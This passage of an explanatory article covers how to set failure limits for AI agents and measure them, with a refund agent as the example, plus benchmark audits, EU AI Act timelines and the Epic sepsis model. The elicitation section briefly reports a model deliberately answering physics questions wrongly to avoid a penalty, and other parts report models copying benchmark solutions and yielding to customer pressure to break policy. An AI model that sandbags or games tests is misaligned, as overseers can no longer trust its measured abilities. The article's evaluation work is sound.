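| Share of errors caught | Wrong large refunds the agent may propose per month | Agent's limit per request |
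|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 50% | 10 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 80% | 25 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 95% | 100 | 1 in 500 |

If a clerk catches 80% of the errors, the agent can make five times as many and still meet the limit. But this relies on the clerk actually catching 80%. If the agent proposes 25 wrong refunds and the clerk catches only 60%, ten get through, which is twice the limit. The higher the assumed catch rate, the more a small overestimate matters. At an assumed 95%, the agent may propose 100 wrong refunds, and a clerk who actually catches 90% lets ten through.

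The shop can measure the share by adding refunds it knows are wrong to the clerk's queue, without sending the money. It should do this under a normal workload, since a clerk who has approved hundreds of correct refunds in a row may stop checking carefully. The clerk can also catch only the errors that reach the queue. Wrongly refused claims never do, and neither will three wrong refunds of $200 on the same request unless the payment system adds them up.

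### Numerical targets in aviation and industry

Engineers in other fields have long set stricter limits for worse failures. For large airliners, the commonly quoted target is that any one failure that could destroy the aircraft should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, has four levels of reliability. As usually summarized, a protective function that acts only when something goes wrong must fail less than once in every 10,000 times it is needed at the highest level. At the lowest, it must fail less than once in 10, a limit that a clerk who misses one wrong refund in five would not meet.

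Grading failures works well for AI too, but the numbers and the methods used to get them do not carry over. Aircraft engineers can often estimate a very small probability by combining the failure rates of parts. If two pumps each fail once in 10,000 hours and fail independently, both will fail in the same hour about once in 100 million hours. Two AI agents that check each other may not fail independently, because they may have learned the same mistake. Suppose each is wrong once in 1,000 requests. Independent errors would coincide once in a million requests, but if the second agent repeats half of the first one's errors, both will be wrong once in 2,000.

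Errors in an AI system resemble design mistakes more than failures from worn-out parts. Aviation engineers are expected to develop and check software more rigorously where a design mistake would be more dangerous, but not to estimate the probability of such a mistake.

Requirements are also harder to set for open-ended tasks. Engineers can list what a pump has to do and how it can fail, but they can't list everything customers might write to a refund agent. The agent's failure rate depends on what customers write. If a trick for getting refunds spreads online, severe failures could multiply overnight even if the agent hasn't changed. A rate of 1 in 10,000 therefore applies only to a particular mix of requests, and the shop has to record that mix along with the limit.

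### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act makes parts of this procedure a legal duty for "high-risk" systems. Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, a legal briefing, lists the high-risk areas, including employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products also counts. An agent that handles shop refunds is not covered by the list, but one that decides welfare claims probably would be. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, having a person involved does not take a system out of the high-risk category. Requiring a clerk's approval could therefore relax the agent's numerical limit, but the legal duties would remain.

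*Article 9* of the EU AI Act, which the European Commission publishes online, covers risk management and requires providers to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and to reduce them until the remaining risk is acceptable. Before the system goes on the market, providers must test it against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose. The tests may include trials in real-world conditions.

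The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk AI systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their life. Providers' instructions must include the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. The system must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example through backups and fail-safe plans.

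Neither article sets a numerical limit on how often a system may fail, and neither does the draft standard on risk management. The standard requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify the acceptable level. A single figure could hardly suit both exam marking and border control. The drawback of leaving this to providers is that a company with a financial interest in releasing a system also decides how often it may fail.

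These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in the listed areas and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The amending law does not change the wording of Articles 9 and 15, according to the copy hosted by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk (*Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). But it requires the Commission to specify, by August 2027, where other product laws protect people at least as well, so that parts of Articles 9 to 15 need not apply.

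The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) gives late technical standards as one reason for the delay. A provider that follows an officially recognised standard is legally presumed to comply. The deadline for the standards moved from April 2025 to August 2026, according to a timeline from the Council of the EU. To save time, the standards bodies decided to skip the final vote on a draft that did well in consultation. Comments from the consultation would then have to wait for the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025).

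The first standard came out in July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a framework for quality management, meaning how a provider organises, controls and documents its work. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives 14 October 2026 as the date it became applicable. A draft of the risk management standard went out for consultation in May.

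Work on accuracy and robustness is further behind. *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from the German standards institute DIN, dates a draft on "Accuracy and robustness" to January 2027, although the summary under that title covers transparency. DIN also lists a separate part on accuracy that began only on 4 August 2026, so the division of the work may still be changing. A provider preparing for the Act can already follow a recognised standard for its procedures, but not for measuring accuracy.

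### Whether policy assumes that AI works

Raji and colleagues argue that debates about AI policy often skip the question of whether a system works at all. They cite a review of AI ethics guidelines that found that few acknowledge AI might not perform as advertised. They add that audits of hiring software mostly check whether it selects protected groups at a high enough rate, and seldom check whether it can identify good candidates. Explaining a decision to an applicant also helps little if the model that produced it is wrong.

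The examples collected by Raji and colleagues show how such an assumption can harm people. Michigan's automated system falsely flagged more than 20,000 cases of unemployment fraud. One of the accused filed for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. Their collection of reported failures, like the AI Incident Database, can't show what share of AI systems fail. In 2022 they also called fears of AI escaping human control "extremely premature", but their main argument doesn't depend on that judgement.

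They go further and say that there is no need to weigh the benefits and drawbacks of a product that doesn't work, because it does not deserve a place on the market. That is persuasive for a system that is nearly always wrong. But most systems work some of the time, and whether the refund agent "works" at 99.5% depends on the limits its operator has set. Raji and colleagues acknowledge part of this difficulty, noting that a vendor's own specification may be too weak for the problem and that "meeting stakeholder expectations" is too broad a definition to be useful.

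Even in 2022 they recognised exceptions, including US guidance on AI in medical devices and the draft of the AI Act. The final Act weakens their criticism further, because it requires providers of high-risk systems to set thresholds, test against them and publish the accuracy. But the complaint that performance gets too little emphasis is still partly right. The duties are not yet in effect, they cover only certain uses, and the standard on accuracy is among the last to be written. It may come late because it is probably harder to agree on a way to measure accuracy in every industry than to agree on good management.

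Consumer law still applies to systems outside the high-risk category. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against misleading claims about a product without proving intent to deceive. The FTC could therefore act against a vendor that advertised the refund agent as 99.9% accurate without evidence. An honest figure of 99.5% would not create that risk, even if the agent made 20 severe errors a month, so the shop has to enforce its limit of five itself.

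## Measuring whether the system can do the task

Once the shop has written down its limits, it can give the agent requests with known correct outcomes and count how many the agent gets right. Most of the work is in choosing the requests, establishing the correct outcomes and making sure the score measures what it appears to measure. In 2026, audits found serious errors in several of the best-known public tests of AI, including some that experts had already checked.

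### Building the test

The test requests should resemble the ones the agent will receive. The shop can draw 200 at random from customers' English and Spanish messages from the past three months. If staff pick them by hand, they will probably choose clear messages about ordinary orders. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that only 17.1% used any random sampling, while 12.3% relied entirely on data that was easy to get. One example it gives is questions from a mathematics exam that bans calculators. The examiners chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good score doesn't predict how a model will do with larger numbers.

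Software can also build test cases from the logs of agents already in use, as *TraceDance* (2026) describes. A separate AI model checked 45 of these cases and flagged four as invalid, so a person should still review such cases before anyone relies on them.

The 200 requests have to stay out of the agent's training data and out of the examples in its instructions. If a customer wrote three times about one order, either all three messages or none of them should be in the test set. Otherwise the agent may have already seen a near copy of a test request.

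Next, a clerk writes an answer key with the correct outcome for each request. The shop's original decisions aren't reliable enough to use as the key, because clerks make mistakes too. A second person should check a sample of the answers. For *MetroLLM-Bench* (2026), a test of language models as assistants in public transport ticket kiosks, an independent annotator checked 50 cases and confirmed all 38 routes, 36 of 38 fares and 49 of 50 outcomes. One of the three disagreements revealed a mistake, where the fare was for two adults but the case called for one.

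The shop also needs a grader, the person or program that compares the agent's result with the key. A program can compare the payment record with the correct amount, but a person or another language model has to judge whether the agent explained a refusal accurately. Graders can be faulty. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) describes repairs to Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for AI agents. In one task, a broken set-up had left the grader without a correct answer, so it accepted wrong outputs. After the repair, the pass rate fell from 53.3% to 36.7%. The shop can check for this fault by deliberately submitting wrong refunds and seeing whether the grader rejects them.

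### The margin of error

Suppose the first version of the agent handles 180 of the 200 requests correctly, a success rate of 90%. A different random 200 would have given a slightly different rate, so the shop should report a range as well. The usual choice is a 95% confidence interval, which comes from a method that captures the true rate in about 95 of every 100 such tests. One good version is the Wilson interval:

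(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the success rate (0.9), n is the number of cases (200), and z is 1.96, the value for a 95% interval. The middle of the interval is (0.9 + 0.0096) ÷ 1.0192 = 0.892. The margin on either side is 1.96 × √(0.00045 + 0.000024) ÷ 1.0192 = 0.042. The interval runs from about 85% to 93%.

A simpler formula, p ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n), gives 86% to 94%, which is close enough here. But it fails when the success rate is near 100%. If an agent succeeds in all 200 cases, the formula gives a margin of zero, while the Wilson interval runs from 98% to 100%.

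Halving the margin takes about four times as many cases. The formula also assumes the cases are independent. If 50 of the 200 messages complain about the same faulty kettle, the agent will probably get nearly all of those 50 right or nearly all of them wrong, so the true margin will be wider than the one the formula gives.

The margin of error matters most when the shop compares versions. A second version that gets 186 requests right scores three points higher, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from about two points worse to eight points better. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks that Bean, Kearns and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

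The agent has to be right about 98.9% of the time to stay within the shop's limits, and even the top of the interval is well below that. Unless the test is flawed, this version is not ready.

### What the average hides

Of the 200 messages, 20 are in Spanish, and the agent gets 12 of those right (60%), compared with 168 of the 180 in English (93%). The average is still 90%, because Spanish messages are only a tenth of the total. If the shop receives 5,000 Spanish messages a month, the agent will mishandle about 2,000 of them.

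With only 20 cases, the Wilson interval for Spanish runs from 39% to 78%. It doesn't overlap with the interval for English, 89% to 96%, so the gap is unlikely to be chance, but its size is very uncertain. The shop could test 200 Spanish messages instead. If the agent again got 60% right, the interval would narrow to 53% to 67%. A plain average over all 380 messages would then be 76%, because Spanish would make up more than half of the test. To estimate the overall rate, the shop would have to weight each language by its real share, which gives 0.9 × 93% + 0.1 × 60% = 90%.

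The shop should choose its groups before it sees the results. If it splits the results 20 ways, by product, region, day of the week and so on, at least one group will probably look bad by chance. It should retest any surprising group on new cases before acting on the result.

### Test cases that leak into training

Contamination occurs when test cases get into a system's training data. Confidence intervals don't account for it. SWE-bench Verified, for example, is a set of 500 real faults in open-source software. A model passes a task if its repair satisfies automatic checks it can't see. But the faults and their original repairs are public, so they can end up in training data.

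OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an experiment in which one model questioned three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each task. Each of them could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Google's model did so for one task when given only the task's ID.

If a model can recite a repair, that proves it has seen the repair before, but doesn't show how much this raised its score. To measure that, testers can write new variants of the test cases and compare the model's scores on the variants and the originals. For a refund request, they would change the names, order numbers, dates and amounts, then work out the correct refund again from the policy. Some of the changes should make a different decision correct. For example, if the policy allows returns for 30 days and the original customer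 wrote on day 28, the customer in the variant could write on day 33, and an agent that has memorised the original will still give the refund.

If the agent gets 180 of the originals right but only 150 of the variants, its score falls by 15 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 8 to 22. A fall to 174 could easily be due to chance. A large fall does not prove contamination, because the variants may be harder. The shop can check this by giving both sets to clerks who have seen neither. If the clerks do equally well on both, memorisation becomes the more likely explanation.

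*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) recommends that benchmarks generate variants in this way instead of using a fixed set of cases. Variants also make it harder for agents to look up answers during a test. Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, dropped a related test called SWE-bench Pro because some models had copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

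### Wrong answer keys

τ-bench, a public test of customer-service agents, includes 50 airline tasks that closely resemble the refund agent's job. The agent talks to a simulated customer, looks up bookings and follows a written policy. Rabanser and colleagues restricted their own study to 26 of these tasks, because Cuadron and colleagues had found errors in the other 24 in 2025.

In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found much the same in a separate check. They counted 25 flawed tasks: nine whose answer key contradicted the policy, eight with ambiguous instructions for the simulated customer, and eight with database or grading errors. Removing these tasks raised the share of tasks an agent solved on all five attempts, averaged over 13 agents, from 20.8% to 40.0%. On average, the agents solved less than 2% of the flawed tasks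 on all five attempts, so those tasks mostly lowered the score.

Even expert review misses many errors in benchmarks. Three software engineers independently reviewed each problem in SWE-bench Verified before OpenAI released the set in 2024. In 2026, OpenAI found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems it audited. The checks for one problem required a function name that the problem never mentioned, so they rejected correct repairs that used a different name. Another problem described only one of the three faults that its checks covered.

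The 59.4% applies only to problems that one of OpenAI's models had not solved consistently, and nobody audited the rest. It comes to 82 problems, or about 16% of the full set of 500. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected test of questions about long documents, acknowledges the same limitation. Its corrections came from questions that one system had answered confidently and got wrong. Checking such questions finds errors efficiently, but it doesn't give an error rate for the whole test.

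OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit, described in its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. A researcher, working from reviews by AI agents, judged 200 of them broken, and software engineers separately judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the test is broken. A different audit of the full set, quoted in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, estimated that 15–24% of tasks were unsolvable. The two figures are compatible because OpenAI also counted tasks whose checks were weak enough to pass an incomplete repair.

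By then, the best models were passing 80.3% of SWE-bench Pro tasks. If 30% of the tasks were broken, a model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those passes could be due to weak checks, and others to memorised repairs or copying. So a high score is not evidence that a test is sound.

Answers to difficult questions are especially hard to check. FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems that experts wrote and vetted, and a typical one takes a specialist several hours. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, from Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the test, reports that in June 2026 Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the set. According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reposts Epoch's announcements, scores rose but the ranking of models stayed broadly similar. A stable ranking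 may be enough for someone choosing between models, but the shop needs to know whether its agent is right 98.9% of the time, and errors in the answer key on just 2% of cases could change that finding.

To estimate how often an answer key is wrong, a tester has to check a random sample of tasks. *SALUS* (2026) did this for BIRD, a test in which models turn ordinary questions into database queries. Reviewers found errors in 68 of 200 randomly chosen tasks (34%, with a 95% interval of about 28% to 41%). BIRD's makers later changed 21 of those 68 tasks in an update.

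The shop should therefore check some of the agent's successes as well as its failures. If five of the 20 failures turn out to be correct decisions marked wrong because of mistakes in the key, the score rises from 180 to 185, or 92.5%. But if the shop also checks 40 of the 180 successes and finds two that were wrongly marked correct, there are probably about nine among all 180. The corrected score is then about 176, or 88%, which is below the original 90%, whereas checking only the failures would have raised it.

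A task can also be impossible for any agent. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) gives rules for finding such tasks, in which the policy forbids the expected action, the database makes it impossible, a necessary step is missing, or the simulated customer asks for something else. Small technical faults can have the same effect. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026), an update to a test of office tasks, found that an agent copying the text of an email exactly as shown would fail all ten email-sending tasks, because the prompt and the answer key represented line breaks differently.

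Some test items have no agreed answer. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026) removed 30 disputed items from a data-processing test because pairs of experts agreed on them only 57.8% of the time. The shop could likewise remove refund cases on which two clerks disagree, but customers would still send such requests, and the test would become easier than the job. The shop would do better to clarify the policy, or to count handing the case to a clerk as the correct answer.

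### Weak elicitation

A capable system can also score badly because testers have not drawn out what it can do. Drawing this out, through prompts, tools and repeated attempts, is called elicitation. In WorkBench, the agent sometimes had to assign work to whoever had the fewest tasks. Its search tool returned only five results, and no other tool could list everyone's tasks, so no agent could have done this reliably.

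Kirgis and colleagues collected similar cases. Errors in using tools accounted for half or more of the failures on some tests, and adding a missing tool often raised performance by more than 10%. Time limits can stop an agent that was about to succeed. In tests of hacking skills, agents kept improving as testers let them generate many times more text. Graders may also count a refusal as inability. A model can even fail on purpose, which a better tool would not fix. One model reasoned that it should answer physics questions incorrectly because scoring too well would bring a penalty.

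The main check is to read the logs of failed cases and see where the agent went wrong. If the refund agent failed eight requests because its order search covered only 90 days, but its operating conditions include orders up to a year old, the shop should fix the search and run the test again. Testers can also raise the time and text limits, add tools or rewrite the instructions, then see whether the score improves. They should try these changes on a validation set, not on the 200 test requests.

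Anyone who reports a score should also describe these settings. Epoch AI publishes its full prompt for FrontierMath, which lets models run Python programs and sets a limit of one million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). The best settings for measuring what a model can do may differ from those the shop can use in practice. If the agent succeeds 97% of the time with ten minutes per request but 90% with the 30 seconds customers will wait, the release decision depends on the 90% figure. The 97% figure shows that the model has the skill and that a faster computer or a simpler process might help.

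### Tests that measure something other than the job

Even a test with a correct answer key and a fair set-up can measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports a claim about the ability it is supposed to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) argues that AI researchers mostly report benchmark scores as if they were capabilities. For instance, they treat a good score on mathematics problems as evidence of "reasoning".

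Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts examine how benchmarks justify such claims. Of the benchmarks reviewed, 53.4% came with some evidence of construct validity, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Another problem was that 21.1% required answers in a specific format, so a model that knew the answer could still fail by formatting it incorrectly. The review covers only conference papers up to 2024, and reviewers who coded the same paper agreed only moderately, so the exact percentages matter less than the general pattern.

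Kirgis and colleagues cite evidence that software maintainers would reject half of the fixes that pass SWE-bench's tests. Many customers will argue when a customer service agent refuses a refund, but only some τ-bench tasks include this. Kirgis and colleagues looked at 13 tasks in which the simulated customer presses the agent to break the policy. Two older models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo, had similar overall scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in, a difference that a shop would miss if it looked only at the overall score.

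To find such gaps, the shop can list the parts of the job and count how many test cases cover each one. The refund agent has to find the order, apply the policy, calculate the amount, make the payment, recognise when to hand over, and keep refusing a persistent customer. If only three of the 200 requests involve a persistent customer, the test provides almost no evidence about that part. The shop should score each part separately, and run separate tests for skills such as following a format. It can also ask experienced clerks to judge complete conversations without seeing the test scores. If the clerks would reject many of the conversations that passed, the test is missing something.

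### A randomized study of medical advice

How well a system performs can also depend heavily on the people who use it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) found this in a randomized study with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden severe headache, and agreed on the right course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

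The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups used a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet searches. Each participant completed up to two scenarios, which gave 600 responses per group. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models for comparison.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
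|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The control group did about as well as the people who had a model to help them at choosing a course of action, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times theirs.

The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, well below their results when tested alone. In 16 of 30 sampled conversations, the first message left out important details. Participants then often left the relevant condition out of their final answer, which caused an even larger drop. Choosing among the models' suggestions was difficult because they offered about 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were correct.

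The researchers also tested two cheaper substitutes for human participants. The first was a set of 236 medical exam questions on the same conditions. Models often scored above 60%, roughly the pass mark, but their scores were largely uncorrelated with how well people did with them. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users were right less than 20% of the time. The second was a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real participants, and their scores did not predict which scenarios people would find difficult. τ-bench also uses simulated customers, so its results may not reflect how well a system works with real ones.

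The participants only imagined having symptoms, and they used models from 2024 that are now well out of date. Bean, Payne and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether their users would do better too. The study is strong evidence that a model's performance alone can greatly overestimate what people achieve with it, but it doesn't show how large that gap is for current models. The refund agent's customers will also leave out order numbers and misunderstand questions, so the shop should test it on their original messages rather than tidy summaries.

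### Whether general benchmarks predict performance in a job

Developers publish scores on dozens of benchmarks, so a small shop may wonder whether it needs its own test. Some evidence suggests that general ability carries over to specific tasks. CED Clinic's *General Purpose AI Models Beat Clinical AI Tools in Medical Study* summarises research in which GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 outperformed two specialised clinical tools on every test used, including one in which clinicians rated answers to real-world queries. Rabanser and colleagues found that the most capable model from each developer was also the best at obeying the rules in their tests, which included requiring proof of identity and charging the correct amount.

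The case against rests on Bean, Payne and colleagues' exam questions and on the two models that differed so much under pressure from customers, but these are weaker evidence about choosing between models than they seem. Bean, Payne and colleagues compared only three models across ten scenarios, so the lack of correlation they found is better evidence of which scenarios people found difficult than of which model would help them most. A much stronger model might still have helped.

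Of the two medical studies, the one that CED Clinic describes assessed the quality of a system's answers, while the one by Bean, Payne and colleagues assessed the decisions people made afterwards. General benchmarks are therefore likely to be most useful for jobs in which the system receives all the facts and its answer is the final product. They are less useful when the result depends on customers, local rules or an unusual database.

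For the refund agent, the shop can reasonably use published scores to narrow 20 possible models to three. It cannot tell from those scores whether any of the three applies its policy correctly 98.9% of the time, because no public benchmark contains that policy. The shop would have to test each model on its own 200 requests, and if the three handled 180, 183 and 186 correctly, it could not yet tell which was best.

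## Testing under changed and worst-case inputs

The shop drew its 200 test requests from the past three months, so the agent's score applies to messages like those. In December, customers will write about gifts someone else bought, and at any time of year a few people will look for wording that gets them money they aren't owed. These problems need separate tests, because a system can pass either one and fail the other. One test measures how much performance remains when the setting changes naturally, and the other looks for the worst result that a small, deliberate change to an input can cause.

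### Kinds of distribution shift

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) treats a system's data as a mixture of domains, such as hospitals, countries or years. In a subpopulation shift, the domains stay the same but their shares change. For example, the refund agent's 90% accuracy combined 93% on English messages with 60% on Spanish ones, which made up a tenth of the total. If the shop starts advertising to Spanish speakers and their share rises to 40%, overall accuracy falls to about 80% (0.6 × 93% + 0.4 × 60%), even though the agent handles each language as well as before. The shop can calculate this without a new test if it has measured accuracy for each group. If it can't predict the shares, it can plan around the worst group's score, because a change in shares can't push overall accuracy below that.

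In domain generalization, the system meets domains that were absent from its training, such as a new hospital or a new model of camera. Testers have no existing scores for these domains, so they have to try the system on domains it has never seen. Many real changes combine new domains with a change in the mix of familiar ones. In one test, Koh and colleagues train models on satellite images from before a certain year, test them on later images, and compare results across regions that appear in both sets.

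Sometimes the inputs stay the same and the right answer changes. If the shop cuts its return period from 30 days to 14, a customer who writes on day 20 no longer qualifies for a refund. The old answer key is then wrong too, so the shop has to update it before testing.

### Holding out sites, periods and groups

Because a random split leaves the same gaps in the training and test sets, testers keep whole sites, periods or groups out of development. The shop could let its developers use messages from before October and save all those from October to December for the test. It should choose changes it expects to occur within the agent's operating conditions, such as the Christmas season or a new product line.

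The shop then compares the agent's scores on ordinary and December requests. Suppose an improved agent handles 380 of 400 ordinary requests correctly (95%) and 344 of 400 December requests (86%). It has retained 91% of its performance (86 ÷ 95). The drop is nine percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 13, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The shop should also report the error rates, because "91% retained" sounds reassuring even though the share of mishandled requests has nearly tripled, from 5% to 14%.

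December requests might be harder. To find out, the developers can tune a copy of the agent on some of the December messages and test it on the rest. If the copy also gets 86%, the requests are probably harder for any version of this agent. If it gets 94%, unfamiliarity caused most of the fall, and tuning on more varied examples should help.

The number of test sites whose data wasn't used to build the system matters as much as the number of cases. Ten thousand cases from one new hospital give a precise score for that hospital but are little help in predicting how the system will perform at the next. Developers with data from five sites can build the system on four, test it on the fifth, and repeat until each site has been the test site. The lowest of the five scores is a better guide than the average to how badly the system might perform at a new site.

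### The Epic sepsis model

A widely used system for predicting sepsis shows what can happen when tests at new sites come late. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection, and about one in three patients who die in US hospitals has it. Early treatment saves lives, but the condition is hard to recognise while it develops. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large supplier of patient-record software, released the system, which scores each hospital patient's risk from 0 to 100 and updates the score several times an hour.

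Epic built and checked its sepsis model with data from 405,000 patient encounters at three health organisations, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic reported an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than one who doesn't. A perfect model would score 1, and random guessing would score 0.5.

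By June 2021, 170 customers representing hundreds of hospitals used Epic's sepsis prediction model. That month, University of Michigan researchers published what they called its first independent validation, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. They examined 38,455 hospitalizations of 27,697 adults at the university's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of these hospitalizations, or 7%.

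The model's AUROC was 0.63. At the hospital's alert threshold, a score of 6, it raised an alert in 6,971 hospitalizations (18%) but caught only 843 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (33%). About 12% of the alerts were correct, so staff would have had to examine eight patients to find one with sepsis. Staff often already knew about the sepsis the model caught. It flagged only 183 patients with sepsis (7% of all sepsis cases) whom clinicians had not promptly given antibiotics.

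Epic objected that the researchers had not calibrated the model for their own patients, had defined sepsis differently and had ignored two published studies of the product, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*. The objection about definitions has some merit. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, whereas the Michigan team used a definition closer to that of US health agencies. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, agreed in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but considered its definition imprecise and of little clinical use. Because both the site and the definition changed, the fall from about 0.8 to 0.63 can't be attributed to the site alone.

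A study of nine hospitals in one network gives cleaner evidence because it compared the model's results across hospitals in a single analysis of more than 800,000 patient encounters. The AUROC ranged from 0.54, barely better than chance, to 0.72. The two lowest results came from the hospitals where sepsis was most common, at about 12% of patients. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model also did worse where more patients had cancer or several conditions at once. Sepsis may be harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick people. Epic's three development sites could not have shown how widely the model's results varied across these hospitals.

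Part of the model's apparent skill came from watching what doctors did. The first version used antibiotic orders as one of its inputs, and doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this mattered in 77,582 Michigan hospitalizations by changing which of the model's scores they counted:

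| Scores counted | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All scores until the patient left hospital | 0.87 |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
| Only those before the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis | 0.47 |

The model had less information to work with at the earlier points, which may account for some of the decline. But an early-warning system has to work early, and by that measure this one did slightly worse than chance. The fault resembles the shortcuts that image classifiers learn, and a test at a new site won't necessarily reveal it, since doctors everywhere order antibiotics for suspected sepsis. Kamran and colleagues found it by testing the model with only the information available when its advice would have been useful.

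Epic released a second version in August 2022. The company had begun work on it in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study came out, according to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* in Becker's Hospital Review. The new version uses an international definition of sepsis, and hospitals can adjust it with their own past data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. Its AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version at the same sites. The new version did better at every site, and its performance varied less between sites.

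A hospital would be unwise to copy another's alert threshold. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the threshold had to be 14 at Michigan but 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. Michigan would miss more cases at 37, and Emory would get more false alarms at 14. Even at each site's own threshold, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. Wong and colleagues also had to exclude patients who met the sepsis criteria within an hour of arrival and before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against relying on scores in that period. This removed 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. All four health systems had first adjusted the model to their own patients, so the study did not measure how it performs without that step.

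Outside testing of the second version also came late. The study appeared three and a half years after the release and used data collected after each site had started using the model. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

Scores do not always drop this much when models are tested outside the developer's sites. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined 22 studies of Epic's models. The last column below, calculated from the review's figures, compares how far each score is above 0.5, the AUROC of a coin flip.

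| What the model predicts | Epic's AUROC | Average in outside studies | Share of skill retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden deterioration | 0.80 | 0.79 | 97% |
| Readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 87% |
| Death (end-of-life care) | 0.89 | 0.76 | 67% |
| Sepsis, first version | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 45–58% |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 44% |

Dividing 0.65 by 0.80 would have suggested that the sepsis model kept about 80% of its performance. The averages are rough because results varied widely between sites and some studies covered only special groups, such as cancer patients. The average for missed appointments comes from two studies. Still, the deterioration model maintained its performance and the end-of-life model did not, and buyers could not have predicted this from Epic's own figures.

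More hospitals now check the accuracy of their AI models themselves. In a survey of US hospitals reported in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), 82% of those using predictive AI in 2024 had evaluated at least some of their models for accuracy. The share that had evaluated all or most of them rose from 63% to 71% in a year. Another 15% did not know whether their hospital had done so. Small, rural and independent hospitals were less likely to run local checks, and they may also differ most from the large centres that publish validation studies.

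### Re-tests of image classifiers

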